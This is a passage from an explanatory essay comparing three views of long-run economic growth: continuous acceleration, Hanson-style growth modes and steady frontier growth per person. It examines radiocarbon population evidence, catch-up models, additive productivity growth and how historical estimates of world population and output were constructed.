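Because the data are so weak, the two sides argued about which view was more plausible before considering the data. Christiano thought that continuous acceleration was simpler, and that people believe in separate revolutions largely because of historical folklore based on the same poor evidence. Garfinkel replied that historians draw on much more than estimates of world output, and thought the two views were about equally plausible without better data. Christiano's point about simplicity is a fair reason not to be impressed by an eight-parameter fit. But a simple rule is a poor guide if the process behind growth changed over time, so choosing between the views also requires evidence about what drove growth in each era.

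### Population surges after farming

Archaeologists can estimate past population growth without written records by radiocarbon dating the charcoal, bones and other material people left behind. Larger populations leave more of this material, so researchers add up the dates from a region, correct for older material being more likely to have decayed, and treat the total as a rough index of population.

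Most of the regional studies that Garfinkel collected show a short, steep rise in population, which their authors often connect with the start of intensive farming. In many, population then stayed flat or fell. Research from Europe shows the same pattern. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compares radiocarbon dates with the share of young people among skeletons in cemeteries, which indicates how many children people were having. Both measures show faster growth after farming arrived. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data* uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates to put the start of the surge about 8,100 years ago and the peak about 7,500 years ago, followed by a thousand years of decline.

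After that, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) found abrupt peaks and troughs for several thousand years.

Some of the declines were severe. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) describes how the population in most regions boomed after the first farmers arrived, then fell within a few hundred years, with later booms and busts around a rising trend. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) adds pollen evidence that forest grew back around Paris between 2900 and 2500 BCE, and in parts of Sweden and Denmark at about the same time or slightly earlier. This suggests that people had abandoned their fields.

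None of this establishes that farming permanently raised the growth rate, and one study found that it did not. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foraging population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming, or starting to, grew at the same long-run rate. The researchers calculated that even a small change, from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman, would double such a low growth rate.

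This evidence fits neither view well. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew more than a hundred times as fast as in Hanson's foraging mode and about half as fast as in his farming mode. If there was a step, it may have come with the warmer and more stable climate after the last ice age, before most people farmed. But the region's population also grew about 18-fold over those 7,000 years with no lasting rise in its growth rate. Under Roodman's rule, with B at 0.55, the rate should have risen almost fivefold, although the rule describes the whole world and need not hold in one region. The growth rate also can't have been 0.04% throughout prehistory, because working backwards at that rate from a billion people in 1800 leaves only a few individuals 50,000 years ago.

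The findings are easier to reconcile if farming sped up each region's growth only temporarily. *A model of long-term population growth* (2024) reports that many regions grew quickly as they adopted farming, but that births and deaths moved back towards balance within a few centuries. A region would end up with more people but not permanently faster growth. World growth could still rise for a long time as farming spread between regions. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) likewise finds little sign of an immediate jump, and says farming's effect is hard to detect until the middle of the period since the ice age, which is roughly when Hanson's farming mode takes over.

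Christiano doubted that the surges are evidence for separate steps. A continuous process with large random shocks also produces sudden rises and falls in individual regions, and researchers may be deciding that "intensive" farming began wherever they see population take off. People who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so the number of dated objects could rise without the population growing. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two views. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (2024) explains the surges by the mechanism behind the continuous view, in which population and innovation increase each other, but says it operates in waves that end in crisis.

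Genetic evidence is even less conclusive. Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, studied DNA inherited through the mother in 20 populations from Africa, Europe and Asia. Most of these populations had expanded, such as one in South Asia about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, but none of the expansions matched the arrival of farming. Hawks (2011), in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, did find a phase of growth in Africa that came with farming, after an earlier one more than 30,000 years ago.

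These studies estimate effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can differ greatly from the number of people alive. If one farming group grows quickly and wipes out its neighbours, the total population may rise while diversity falls. Garfinkel used such data in an early draft, but after a commenter raised this problem, he agreed that the data were probably weak evidence of total population. The same caution applies to the oldest figures in Hanson's series, which also rely on genetic evidence.

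### Whether the eras differ in kind

Garfinkel also argues that different things drove growth in each era. Foragers who moved from place to place could not accumulate much equipment, and most of the changes in their numbers may be due to human evolution and the climate. Farmers grew richer or more numerous by clearing land, spreading better crops and keeping more draft animals. Nearly all their energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Fossil fuels removed the limit this put on growth, and organised research became a source of growth that had hardly existed before.

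Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden step less likely. Unless the changes all happened together, their effects would be spread out and growth would speed up gradually. The logic is right, but the changes may have caused one another. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Once the income from machines and research paid for more of both, growth could continue and spread to other countries.

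China is the most difficult case for the idea that scale alone explains the industrial revolution. In the eighteenth century it had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but Britain produced far more of the important inventions. China's population also grew very fast, apparently because American crops such as maize and potatoes could grow on poor land, but this did not bring more innovation, at least not within two centuries. In one set of estimates that Garfinkel cites, income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and industry's share of the economy halved.

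Christiano thought that two centuries was too short a time to judge. In a model of 10,000 years, with random variation on the order of 500 years, it hardly matters whether Europe or China industrialised first. That defence works, but if the model cannot distinguish a rapid take-off from five more centuries of farming, it does not explain why the industrial revolution happened when it did, and it is harder to trust for forecasting the next few decades.

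Hanson's model has a theoretical weakness. Every mode is present from the beginning, and only time determines when it takes over. In the model, the industrial mode halves every 15 years going back from 1903, so in the year 1000 it was about a billion billion times smaller, a tiny fraction of one person's output. Roodman objected that nothing in the model explains how the state of the economy produces the next step. Hanson suggested that a new mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Garfinkel pointed out that economists also have models in which an industrial sector takes off once technology has advanced far enough. Both answers make steps more plausible, but Hanson's also brings back part of the continuous view, because the size of the economy would help determine when a step occurs.

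### Whether another step will come

To project the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will resemble earlier ones in how many times output doubles before a new mode arrives and in how much shorter the new doubling time is. In the preferred version, the change from farming to industry cut the doubling time from 909 years to 6.3, a factor of about 144. Cutting 6.3 years by the same factor gives a little over two weeks. The factors from the other past changes give 1.3 and 2.1 weeks. The plain four-mode sum gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to 4 years.

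The dates are less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode in the four-mode sum, it ends in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode is used. In the preferred version, the same assumption gives 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed by the 2000 revision. Hanson got later dates, 2067 and 2075, by counting doublings of each mode instead of total output. In one illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

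The projection rests on two or three past transitions, one of which may be only an artefact of the plain sum. The close agreement between 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks is less impressive than it seems, because one of these figures comes from comparing foraging with the growth of animal brains, which is not economic growth. Hanson became more cautious over time. In the May 2000 version he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but in a later version, quoted on the blog Cold Takes, he wrote that it "could see" one. Karnofsky, who writes the blog, finds no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern but still considers the projection a reasonable guess.

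Others think the steps may be over. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, argues that the great break already happened in the long nineteenth century, and that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. Roodman also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations are in the past. But Roodman notes that anyone who accepts Hanson's reasoning can apply it again, to conclude that after a mode that doubles output in days or weeks, the next could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Steps that keep getting closer together would have much the same result as hyperbolic growth. Hanson expects growth to reach physical limits first, probably within a few decades of the next step.

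Garfinkel leans towards the step view and thinks it allows for another step. By Garfinkel's account, someone fully convinced of the view could reason simply from the two past jumps in the growth rate that the chance of at least one more is above 50%. That estimate has no time limit, and the likely timing depends on how one measures the length of an era. The earlier eras lasted for millennia, so the industrial era has barely begun if one counts in years. Hanson and Christiano both prefer to count doublings of output. By that measure, the industrial era has already lasted about as long as the farming era did, and another change this century would not be surprising.

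## The view that growth per person sped up once and has been steady since

The continuous view and the step view are both about total output. The third view starts from output per person in the frontier economy, the country at or near the highest productivity of its time. On this view, growth per person there rose once, during industrialisation, to about 2% a year and has stayed close to that since. Any later rise in world growth would have come from population growth and from poorer countries catching up.

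### The American record

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which economists usually treat as the frontier for the past century or so. *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts US output per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise, or about 2% a year. The Great Depression and the Second World War pushed output far from this trend, but it returned each time.

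The average is lower if the period starts earlier. Roodman's technical paper puts it at 1.7% a year since 1820, and the blog Nintil gives 1.76% since 1800 and 1.95% since 1870, based on Maddison's data. Nintil's two figures imply that growth averaged only about 1.4% between 1800 and 1870. So American growth sped up during the nineteenth century, and the steady period has lasted about 150 years rather than 200.

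Modest changes in the growth rate are also hard to see on a logarithmic chart. Nintil took an exponential curve and added random noise, several temporary surges and a permanent 10% increase in the growth rate from 1950 onwards (from 2% to 2.2%, say). An ordinary exponential still fitted the result. After 70 years, that increase makes people about 15% richer than they would have been, which is hard to see on a chart where incomes have quadrupled anyway. A doubling of the rate to 4% would be obvious, since incomes would have risen almost 16-fold. The American record is therefore good evidence that the growth rate per person has not doubled since 1870, but much weaker evidence that it has stayed exactly constant.

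Nobody has a fully satisfying explanation for why growth per person has been steady. Nintil compares each technology to a mine, which yields little at first, then a lot, then less and less. If new mines open at irregular intervals, their total output can still be fairly smooth. This explains why growth doesn't fluctuate much, but not why the rate is 2% rather than 1% or 4%, or why it has stayed there while the number of researchers has grown enormously.

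### Lucas's model of late starters

In *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000), the economist Robert Lucas offered a simple explanation of how world growth could keep rising while the frontier grew steadily. In his model, every country is equally poor and stagnant until one starts to grow at 2% a year, around 1800. The others start later, at random dates. A country that starts late grows faster than the leader because it can adopt existing methods, and it slows towards 2% as it catches up.

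A version with only two countries shows how this affects the total. The countries have equal, constant populations and start with the same income. The leader grows at 2% a year from year 0. The follower stagnates for 100 years, by which time the leader is about seven times as rich. The follower then grows at 2% a year plus a catch-up bonus, set here at 2.5 percentage points times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's income to its own.

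| Year | Leader's growth | Follower's growth | Growth of the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Just before 100 | 2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Just after 100 | 2% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| 117 | 2% | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| 155 | 2% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Combined growth accelerates for the first 117 years, then falls back towards the leader's rate, which stays constant throughout. Extending the early trend would therefore wrongly predict continued acceleration. If many countries start at different times, combined growth rises gradually instead of jumping in year 100, but the eventual decline is the same.

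Real countries have done something like this, though not reliably. Romer (2015), in *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities*, plots each country's growth from 1960 to 1981 against its 1960 income relative to that of the United States. The points form a triangle whose upper edge slopes down, as Lucas's model requires. Some countries with less than a fifth of American income grew by more than 6% a year, while the fastest growth among richer countries was lower. But most poor countries were well below the upper edge, so being behind made fast growth possible but not likely.

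This is the weakest part of the model as a forecast. Lucas assumes that every country starts sooner or later, but world growth depends heavily on when. If the remaining poor countries start soon, their catch-up growth could keep the world rate above 2% for decades; otherwise it falls back earlier.

### The composition effect

In the table, combined growth rises from 1% to 1.8% before the follower has grown at all. This is the composition effect that made growth rise smoothly in Hanson's sum of exponentials, and a short derivation gives its exact size.

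Suppose each region's output grows at its own constant rate gᵢ, and let wᵢ be its share of world output. World growth is the average of the regional rates, weighted by output:

g = Σ wᵢgᵢ

A region's share rises if it grows faster than the world as a whole and falls if it grows more slowly:

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(gᵢ − g)

Because the regional rates are constant, only the changing shares can move the world rate, so

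dg/dt = Σ gᵢwᵢ(gᵢ − g)

The weighted gaps between the regional rates and their average always add up to zero. One can therefore subtract g × Σ wᵢ(gᵢ − g) from the right-hand side without changing its value, which leaves

dg/dt = Σ wᵢ(gᵢ − g)²

This is the variance of the regional growth rates, weighted by output. A variance can't be negative, so if regions grow at different constant rates, the world growth rate must rise. How fast it rises depends on how much the regions differ in growth rate and how evenly they share world output.

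For example, suppose one region produces 90% of world output and grows by 0.2% a year, while another produces 10% and grows by 2%. Neither region's population changes, so output per person in each grows at the same rate as its total output.

| Year | Fast region's share of output | World growth rate | World output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.38% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.92% | 1.8 |
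| 200 | 80% | 1.63% | 6.6 |
| 300 | 96% | 1.93% | 40 |

At the start the weighted variance is small, and the world growth rate rises by only about 0.003 percentage points a year. It rises fastest, at 0.008 points a year, after about 123 years, when the two regions are the same size. It then levels off as the fast region becomes nearly the whole economy.

A superexponential curve fitted to the early part of these numbers would give a badly wrong forecast. Over the first 200 years, output grows 6.6-fold and its growth rate rises 4.3-fold. If the growth rate depended on the level of output, the scale exponent would have to be about 0.77 to match that rise, and the formula for the time to a singularity would then predict infinite output about 80 years later. World growth actually never reaches 2%.

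The effect cannot push world growth above the rate of the fastest region, so whenever world output per person has grown faster than the frontier's, catch-up growth must be part of the reason. Because the effect takes regional growth rates as given, it can explain how the world's average growth rate rose after one region started growing at 2%, but not why that region started.

### How far back 2% growth can go

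Romer argues that growth at the frontier must have sped up at some point. Suppose that income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had been growing by 2% a year for a thousand years. Growth at that rate multiplies income by about 400 million, so income in the year 1000 would have been a hundredth of a cent a year in today's money, which is too little for anyone to live on. If growth had been falling over the period, the starting income would have been even lower.

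Romer cites estimates for the United States and twelve countries of Western Europe in which output per person is now about 64 times what it was in the year 1000. That increase amounts to six doublings, which take 210 years at 2% growth a year. Growth at the modern rate therefore cannot have begun much before 1790, unless people before then were poorer than in the year 1000.

This proves that growth per person sped up at least once, but it does not show how. A sudden jump from zero to 2% in 1790 would produce the 64-fold rise, but so would growth that began in 1710, rose evenly to 2% by 1870 and stayed there. In either case, there could have been long booms and slumps earlier that cancelled out.

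Romer himself thinks growth has continued to speed up. On a logarithmic chart of the same region, the lines for population and output per person both get steeper over time. He points out that this is a problem for models in which technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy. In those models, faster population growth should go with slower growth in output per person, but historically the two growth rates rose together.

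That is a strong objection to extending a constant rate over all of history. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that growth has been steady since 1870, because a chart covering two millennia shows little about changes within the last 150 years. The early income figures are also not fully independent of the argument. Romer suspects that the same back-of-the-envelope calculation influenced Maddison when he estimated past incomes by projecting backwards.

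Romer has another reason for thinking that living standards have sped up. Output per person leaves out health, and people now live far longer than they did in 1800, so a measure that included health would show a larger rise in the rate of improvement. This is probably right, but the steady view is only about output per person.

### British growth came in stages

Britain led the world in productivity for most of the nineteenth century, so it is a better guide than the United States to how the frontier began to grow. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) includes a long British series from the Maddison Project, the research group that continues Maddison's work. It shows output per person growing by about 0.5% a year from 1800 to 1850, 1% from 1850 to 1900, 0.8% from 1900 to 1950, and a little over 2% from 1950 to 2000. World Bank figures reproduced in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for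 the United Kingdom* (2025) show similar growth for part of the final period, with output per person rising from about $15,300 in 1960 to $19,100 in 1969, or 2.5% a year.

British growth per person roughly quadrupled over two centuries, in stages, and was fastest at the end, which seems to count against the steady view. But by 1950 Britain had long been behind the United States, and some of its later growth was catching up. France was poorer than Britain in 1950 and grew faster over the next fifty years, at nearly 3% a year, as one would expect if catch-up growth was important.

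A fairer test would follow the frontier from one country to the next, using Britain until the late nineteenth century and the United States after that. Growth per person would then go from around 0.5% to 1% and then to 2%, where it stays. This still looks more like a transition that took a century or so than a single jump, and during it nobody could have distinguished it from the middle of a superexponential curve. The strongest evidence for the steady view is that growth per person in the United States is no faster now than it was in 1870, even though the world economy has doubled in size many times since.

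The dip after 1900 deserves less weight than the other British figures. Two world wars fell in that half-century, and the figures were later revised. The Maddison Project had to reconcile the British and American series with new estimates of how the two countries compared in 1907–09. According to notes on the database that Our World in Data (2025) hosts, the project did so by changing the British figures for 1908 to 1950. Adjusting the American series instead would have produced a different growth rate for Britain.

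### The claim that productivity grows in a straight line

Some economists object to the steady view from the opposite direction. They think that the percentage rate at the frontier has been falling for decades, because what stays constant is the amount that productivity gains each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, makes this claim about total factor productivity (TFP), which is output after allowing for the quantities of labour and capital that went into producing it. In the standard equation,

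Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours worked, and α is about 0.3. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers everything that lets the same hours and machines produce more. Economists normally assume that A grows by a constant percentage each year. Philippon finds that in the US it has instead grown by a constant amount since 1947, about 0.0245 a year if its 1947 level is set to 1. That gain was 2.45% in 1947, but only about 1.2% after 40 years, because productivity had doubled.

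To test this, Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to productivity data for 1947–83 and used them to predict 1984–2019. Both fitted the earlier period equally well, but after 1983 the straight line stayed close to actual productivity while the exponential curve rose far above it. On Philippon's account, economists have spent decades trying to explain a productivity slowdown that appears only because they compared the data with the wrong curve.

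Incomes do not rise in a straight line, however, because higher productivity (A) makes it profitable to invest in more capital, which raises output again. In the long run, output per hour is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), or about A^1.43. The figures below assume that capital kept pace throughout.

| Year | Productivity (1947 = 1) | Productivity growth | Growth of output per hour | Yearly gain in output per hour (1947 level = 1) |
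|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.035 |
| 1988 | 2 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.047 |
| 2029 | 3 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.056 |

Under additive growth, output per person rises by a larger amount each year, so its line curves upwards, but its percentage growth rate falls and eventually approaches zero. Menzie Chinn judged on Econbrowser that US output per person looks more exponential than linear. That is compatible with Philippon's claim, since both kinds of growth produce an upward curve.

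Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of model. Philippon calculates that, if population stayed constant, US output would double between 2020 and 2060 under the exponential model, with a range from 1.6 to 2.6 times its 2020 level. Under the additive model, output would reach 1.59 times its 2020 level, with a range from 1.42 to 1.76.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) test the claim more formally. They forecast productivity ten years ahead with an exponential model and an additive one, using only past data and letting each model's trend drift over time, and compare the forecasts from 1900 to 2022. They initially give the exponential model a 90% probability. The data cannot distinguish the models before about 1960, but from around 1980 the additive model has nearly all the probability, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Its typical forecast error is about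 a third smaller than the exponential model's.

Some of the additive model's advantage could have had nothing to do with the trend. Swings in US productivity growth were much larger before the Second World War than after it, at 4.9% against 1.5% in Philippon's data, but they hardly changed when measured in absolute amounts. An exponential model that assumes percentage swings of a constant size will therefore do badly even if its trend is right. Jones and colleagues checked this by letting the size of the swings change between periods in both models. The additive model still did better, which is a good answer to the objection, at least for the United States.

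They also find that professional forecasts of productivity are closer to the additive model, but this evidence is less persuasive. By their own rough calculation, the two models' curves take about ten years to separate by more than the usual noise if growth is 2% a year, and about sixteen years if it is 1.2%, which is nearer to recent American growth. A ten-year forecast made today would look much the same under either model, so the test mainly shows that forecasters expect slow growth.

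The international evidence is fairly strong but less consistent than the summaries suggest. The additive model forecasts better in 22 of 23 countries since 1950. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, but in their table of forecast errors Ireland fits the pattern and Greece does not. In Taiwan, productivity rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017 along a nearly straight line, while China's record is ambiguous. Philippon finds that yearly gains fell by more than half in the euro area and Japan after 1990, so they are not constant everywhere. In a later abstract of their paper, Jones and colleagues make the narrower claim that US growth is "conditionally additive" and that the international data are consistent with this.

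*Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2018) often comes up in this debate, but it is weaker evidence about the frontier. It covers the total output of 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013, only two of which had exponential growth above the 2–3% that policymakers regard as normal. But many of these countries were still catching up with the United States in 1960, and population growth has slowed in most of them since. Both would lower total output growth even if the frontier had advanced by exactly 2% a year.

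The statistical dispute reflects a disagreement about how discoveries build on one another. Growth is exponential if each advance makes later advances proportionally larger. Philippon argues that this needs a closed loop, and that most examples lack one. A better microscope may help researchers find new drugs, but the gain doesn't multiply unless those drugs help someone build a still better microscope. Philippon also considers what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. US productivity today would be 58% higher under exponential growth and about 10% higher under additive growth. Philippon finds the larger figure implausible. Readers who think electricity made many later inventions possible may disagree, and the thought experiment doesn't show that they are wrong.

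The additive model does worse on Romer's test than the exponential one. If productivity was 1 in 1947 and had always gained 0.0245 a year, it would have been zero in 1906. The yearly gain must have been smaller in the past, as Philippon accepts. Philippon uses British output per person before 1890 and finds that growth first became positive between 1650 and 1700 and that the gains got larger around 1830. They got larger again in the United States around 1930, after factories and homes had adopted electricity on a large scale.

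With productivity in 1890 set at 1, Jones and colleagues estimate that it rose by about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and has risen by about 0.07 a year since 1950. The yearly gain became about three and a half times as large, roughly in proportion to productivity itself, which had about tripled between 1890 and 1947. Exponential growth would require this proportionality over the long run. Growth can therefore be linear within each period and still look exponential across several, as long as new technologies keep raising the yearly gain. We can't tell from the postwar data whether the gain will rise again, because they contain no such break. If it doesn't, frontier growth will keep drifting down from 2%, and the steady view will prove too optimistic.

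## How past world output was estimated and what the estimates can show

The steady view can be supported mostly with modern statistics, but the other two require figures for times when nobody measured output. Roodman's series, for instance, puts world output in 5000 BCE at $2.02 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 5 million people multiplied by $404 each. The population figure comes from a historical atlas published in 1978. The $404 comes from a formula that starts at bare subsistence in 10,000 BCE and adds a little as population grows.

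In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, De Long (1998) was the first to estimate world output over a million years, and gave three figures for 5000 BCE.

| Series | People | Output per person (1990 dollars) | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 5 million | $404 | $2.02 billion |
| De Long, standard measure | 5 million | $381 | $1.91 billion |
| De Long, constant income before 1500 | 5 million | $115 | $0.57 billion |
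| De Long, preferred | 5 million | $103 | $0.51 billion |

The two lowest figures include an allowance for goods that people could not yet buy. All four use the same 5 million people.

### Where the population figures come from

Newberry reviewed six data sets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and called the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". The best estimates add up regional figures from specialists and adjust them for what historians know about wars, famines and farming. One of the weakest kind is the estimate for the time before 10,000 BCE in Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*, which relied partly on how densely gorillas live today.

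In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane calls the figures before 1500 in McEvedy and Jones's atlas "little more than guesses" for most countries. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, but they gave population figures back to 400 BCE. They also often inferred a country's population from their view of how its economy was doing, so anyone who uses these figures to measure economic growth is partly measuring that view.

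Most later researchers built on the atlas. Kremer used it for 10,000 BCE to 1900 and added United Nations figures for later years and three estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey for earlier ones. De Long took his population figures from Kremer. Maddison made some of his own estimates but drew heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500. Climate researchers often use HYDE, a database of past population and land use, but Newberry found its 2017 version essentially identical to the atlas apart from better modern data and some regional additions of unclear origin. In the atlas, McEvedy and Jones had relied on work from decades earlier.

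Agreement among Kremer, Maddison and HYDE is not independent confirmation of their estimates. Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, because authors copied, adjusted or extended earlier figures. De Long also found the estimates close, and warned that this did not mean they were correct, "just that they are the same". Some estimates differ by more. A comparison by the U.S. Census Bureau lists estimates of world population in 1750 from 629 million to 961 million, though most lie between 700 and 805 million.

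The figures for more recent centuries have a similar history. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the consensus on population growth after 1650 to one scholar, Walter Willcox. A few others modified his numbers, and the United Nations endorsed them. Willcox wanted to show that population had grown in the seventeenth century because of European expansion, and Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this aim probably distorted the figures.

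HYDE at least comes with error ranges. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, give an error of about 1% either way for 2000, 5% for 1900, 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 50% for 850 and 75% for the year 1. For 10,000 BCE, Newberry quotes a range of 95% and Roodman uses 100%. Roodman's series has 168 million people in the year 1, so an error of 75% either way means a range of 42 million to 294 million. The researchers based the ranges partly on published disagreements and partly on their own judgement. They do not state how likely the true figure is to fall within the ranges, and they also give a second set twice as wide.

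Another drawback of HYDE for studying growth is that it fills the gaps between estimates to produce evenly spaced figures. These are useful for climate models, but fitting a growth curve to them counts the filled-in values as observations, which makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. Roodman therefore avoided HYDE's population figures and used only its error ranges.

Figures for still earlier times are the weakest. Hanson rejected Deevey's figures as "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that the area and population density given for that estimate multiply to 9.65 million people, about nineteen times as many, and its author agreed there was probably an error. Roodman went back to Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

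### Three ways to fill in output per person

Most series for output per person start from the work of Angus Maddison. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (Maddison 2003) gives estimates of world output for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for several later dates. Maddison warned that for years before 1820 the documents were weaker and the "element of conjecture bigger". His regional figures for the earliest dates are nearly all round numbers close to subsistence. For the year 1, he put output per person at exactly $450 in each of China, India, the rest of Asia and Western Europe, and at $400 in each of Latin America, Eastern Europe and Japan.

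World output per person in these figures falls from $445 to $436 between the years 1 and 1000. About half of that fall comes from Maddison's judgement that output per person in Western Europe dropped from $450 to $400, both round numbers, after the Roman Empire collapsed. About a third comes from the smaller share of the world's people living in Asia by 1000, where output per person was $450.

For 1500 to 1820, Maddison often assumed a growth rate and worked backwards from later figures. He gives Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland the same growth in output per person, 0.17% a year. He did have other evidence for the general direction. The share of Western Europeans living in towns of more than 10,000 people rose from almost nothing in the year 1000 to 10.6% in 1800, which suggests that farmers were producing a growing surplus. In China the share rose only from 3% to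 3.8%.

Even in England, where records are unusually good, historians have disagreed about whether people were getting richer. Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins found that builders' wages in southern England bought 60% less in 1800 than in 1500. Maddison estimated that British output per person more than doubled between 1500 and 1820. He argued that builders were only about 5% of the workforce and that the wage records did not show how many days they worked. He also cited the historian Jan de Vries, who used lists of dead people's belongings to find that nearly every generation after about 1650 left more and better possessions than the one before. This supports Maddison's view, but few other countries have such records.

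De Long used a different method for the years before 1820. From the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, world population grew faster when output per person was higher. Each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of output per person. One would expect a link like this in a Malthusian economy, so De Long reversed it and inferred past incomes from past population growth. The published figures imply that a population with no growth had about $340 a head, so the method amounts to

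output per person ≈ $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

For 5000 BCE, De Long averaged the growth rates of three neighbouring intervals, which comes to about 0.035% a year. The formula then gives $340 + $1,165 × 0.035, or $381.

Roodman objects that the link between income and population growth comes from a period when the world was leaving the Malthusian pattern, so it may not hold for the millennia before that. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because income and population growth both rose over the period, and two rising series will correlate whether or not one drives the other.

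Roodman instead starts from an assumed $400 in 10,000 BCE and uses a later revision of Maddison's figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Between those dates, output per person changes in step with population. From 10,000 BCE to the year 1, population rises 42-fold and output per person rises from $400 to $467, so each doubling of population adds about 2.9% to income:

output per person = $400 × (population / 4 million)^0.041

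Five million people in 5000 BCE gives $404.

The methods give different answers about whether output per person rose or fell, as well as by how much. Between the years 1 and 1000, De Long's standard measure rises from $404 to $494, while the revised Maddison figures fall from $467 to $453. Neither result is based on evidence about how people lived. De Long's figure rises because the population estimates show faster growth around the year 1000 (0.13% a year) than around the year 1 (0.055%).

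The Black Death is a better test, because historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after it killed so many people. Roodman's interpolation has world output per person fall from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, only because population fell. De Long's method has it rise from $331 to $476, but partly because the 1300 figure is calculated from an average growth rate that includes the plague years. Roodman's separate figures for France, which draw on wage and price records, show output per person rising by 26% over that century.

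### Why early output is mostly population

Before the year 1, Roodman's output per person varies with population to the power of 0.041. Multiplying by population to get total output gives

output = a constant × population^1.041

In this part of the series, output therefore grows 1.041 times as fast as population at every date, so output growth speeds up exactly when population growth does. Testing this part of the series for accelerating output means testing McEvedy and Jones's population figures.

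Population also dominates the full series. Roodman fitted the growth model to population alone from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found a scale exponent B of 0.56, almost the same as for output.

De Long's series has the same limitation in a stronger form, because its output per person depends only on population growth. Whenever population growth speeds up, output per person rises too. The series with constant income before 1500 rules out any such rise in that period. None of these series can show whether output per person was already speeding up before the industrial revolution, because in each case the answer follows from the researcher's assumption.

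Newberry nevertheless concludes that output per person had only one important turning point, the industrial revolution, because charts of it stay mostly flat until about 1800. This may be true, but the flat part of the chart is weak evidence for it. Newberry rejects the constant-income series because it assumes most of the answer, but De Long's standard measure, which Newberry prefers, also assumes an answer, though a different one.

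In a version of the paper published by Equitable Growth (2014), De Long added an argument that most people were poor before 1500. A population with plenty of food and land can grow by about 2.5% a year, but the world's grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so most people must have lived close to subsistence. De Long then checked this against the heights of skeletons, which are better evidence because they do not depend on population estimates. Men in farming societies before industrialisation averaged about 63 inches, against 69 inches today, and heights showed no consistent trend between the start of farming and the industrial revolution.

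This supports the view that living standards changed little over those millennia. But heights are too rough a measure to tell whether output per person was $404 or $494. They also cast doubt on the earliest figures, because people before farming were about as tall as people today. If foragers ate better than the farmers who replaced them, output per person may have fallen when farming spread. But in Roodman's series, it is lowest in 10,000 BCE and rises from there.

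### Goods that did not exist

Figures like Maddison's value past goods at recent prices. They measure how much more people can buy, but leave out the benefit of having entirely new kinds of things to buy. De Long wrote that he would have been "extremely unhappy" to keep the same income but be able to buy only what people made before 1800, yet the standard figures would show no loss.

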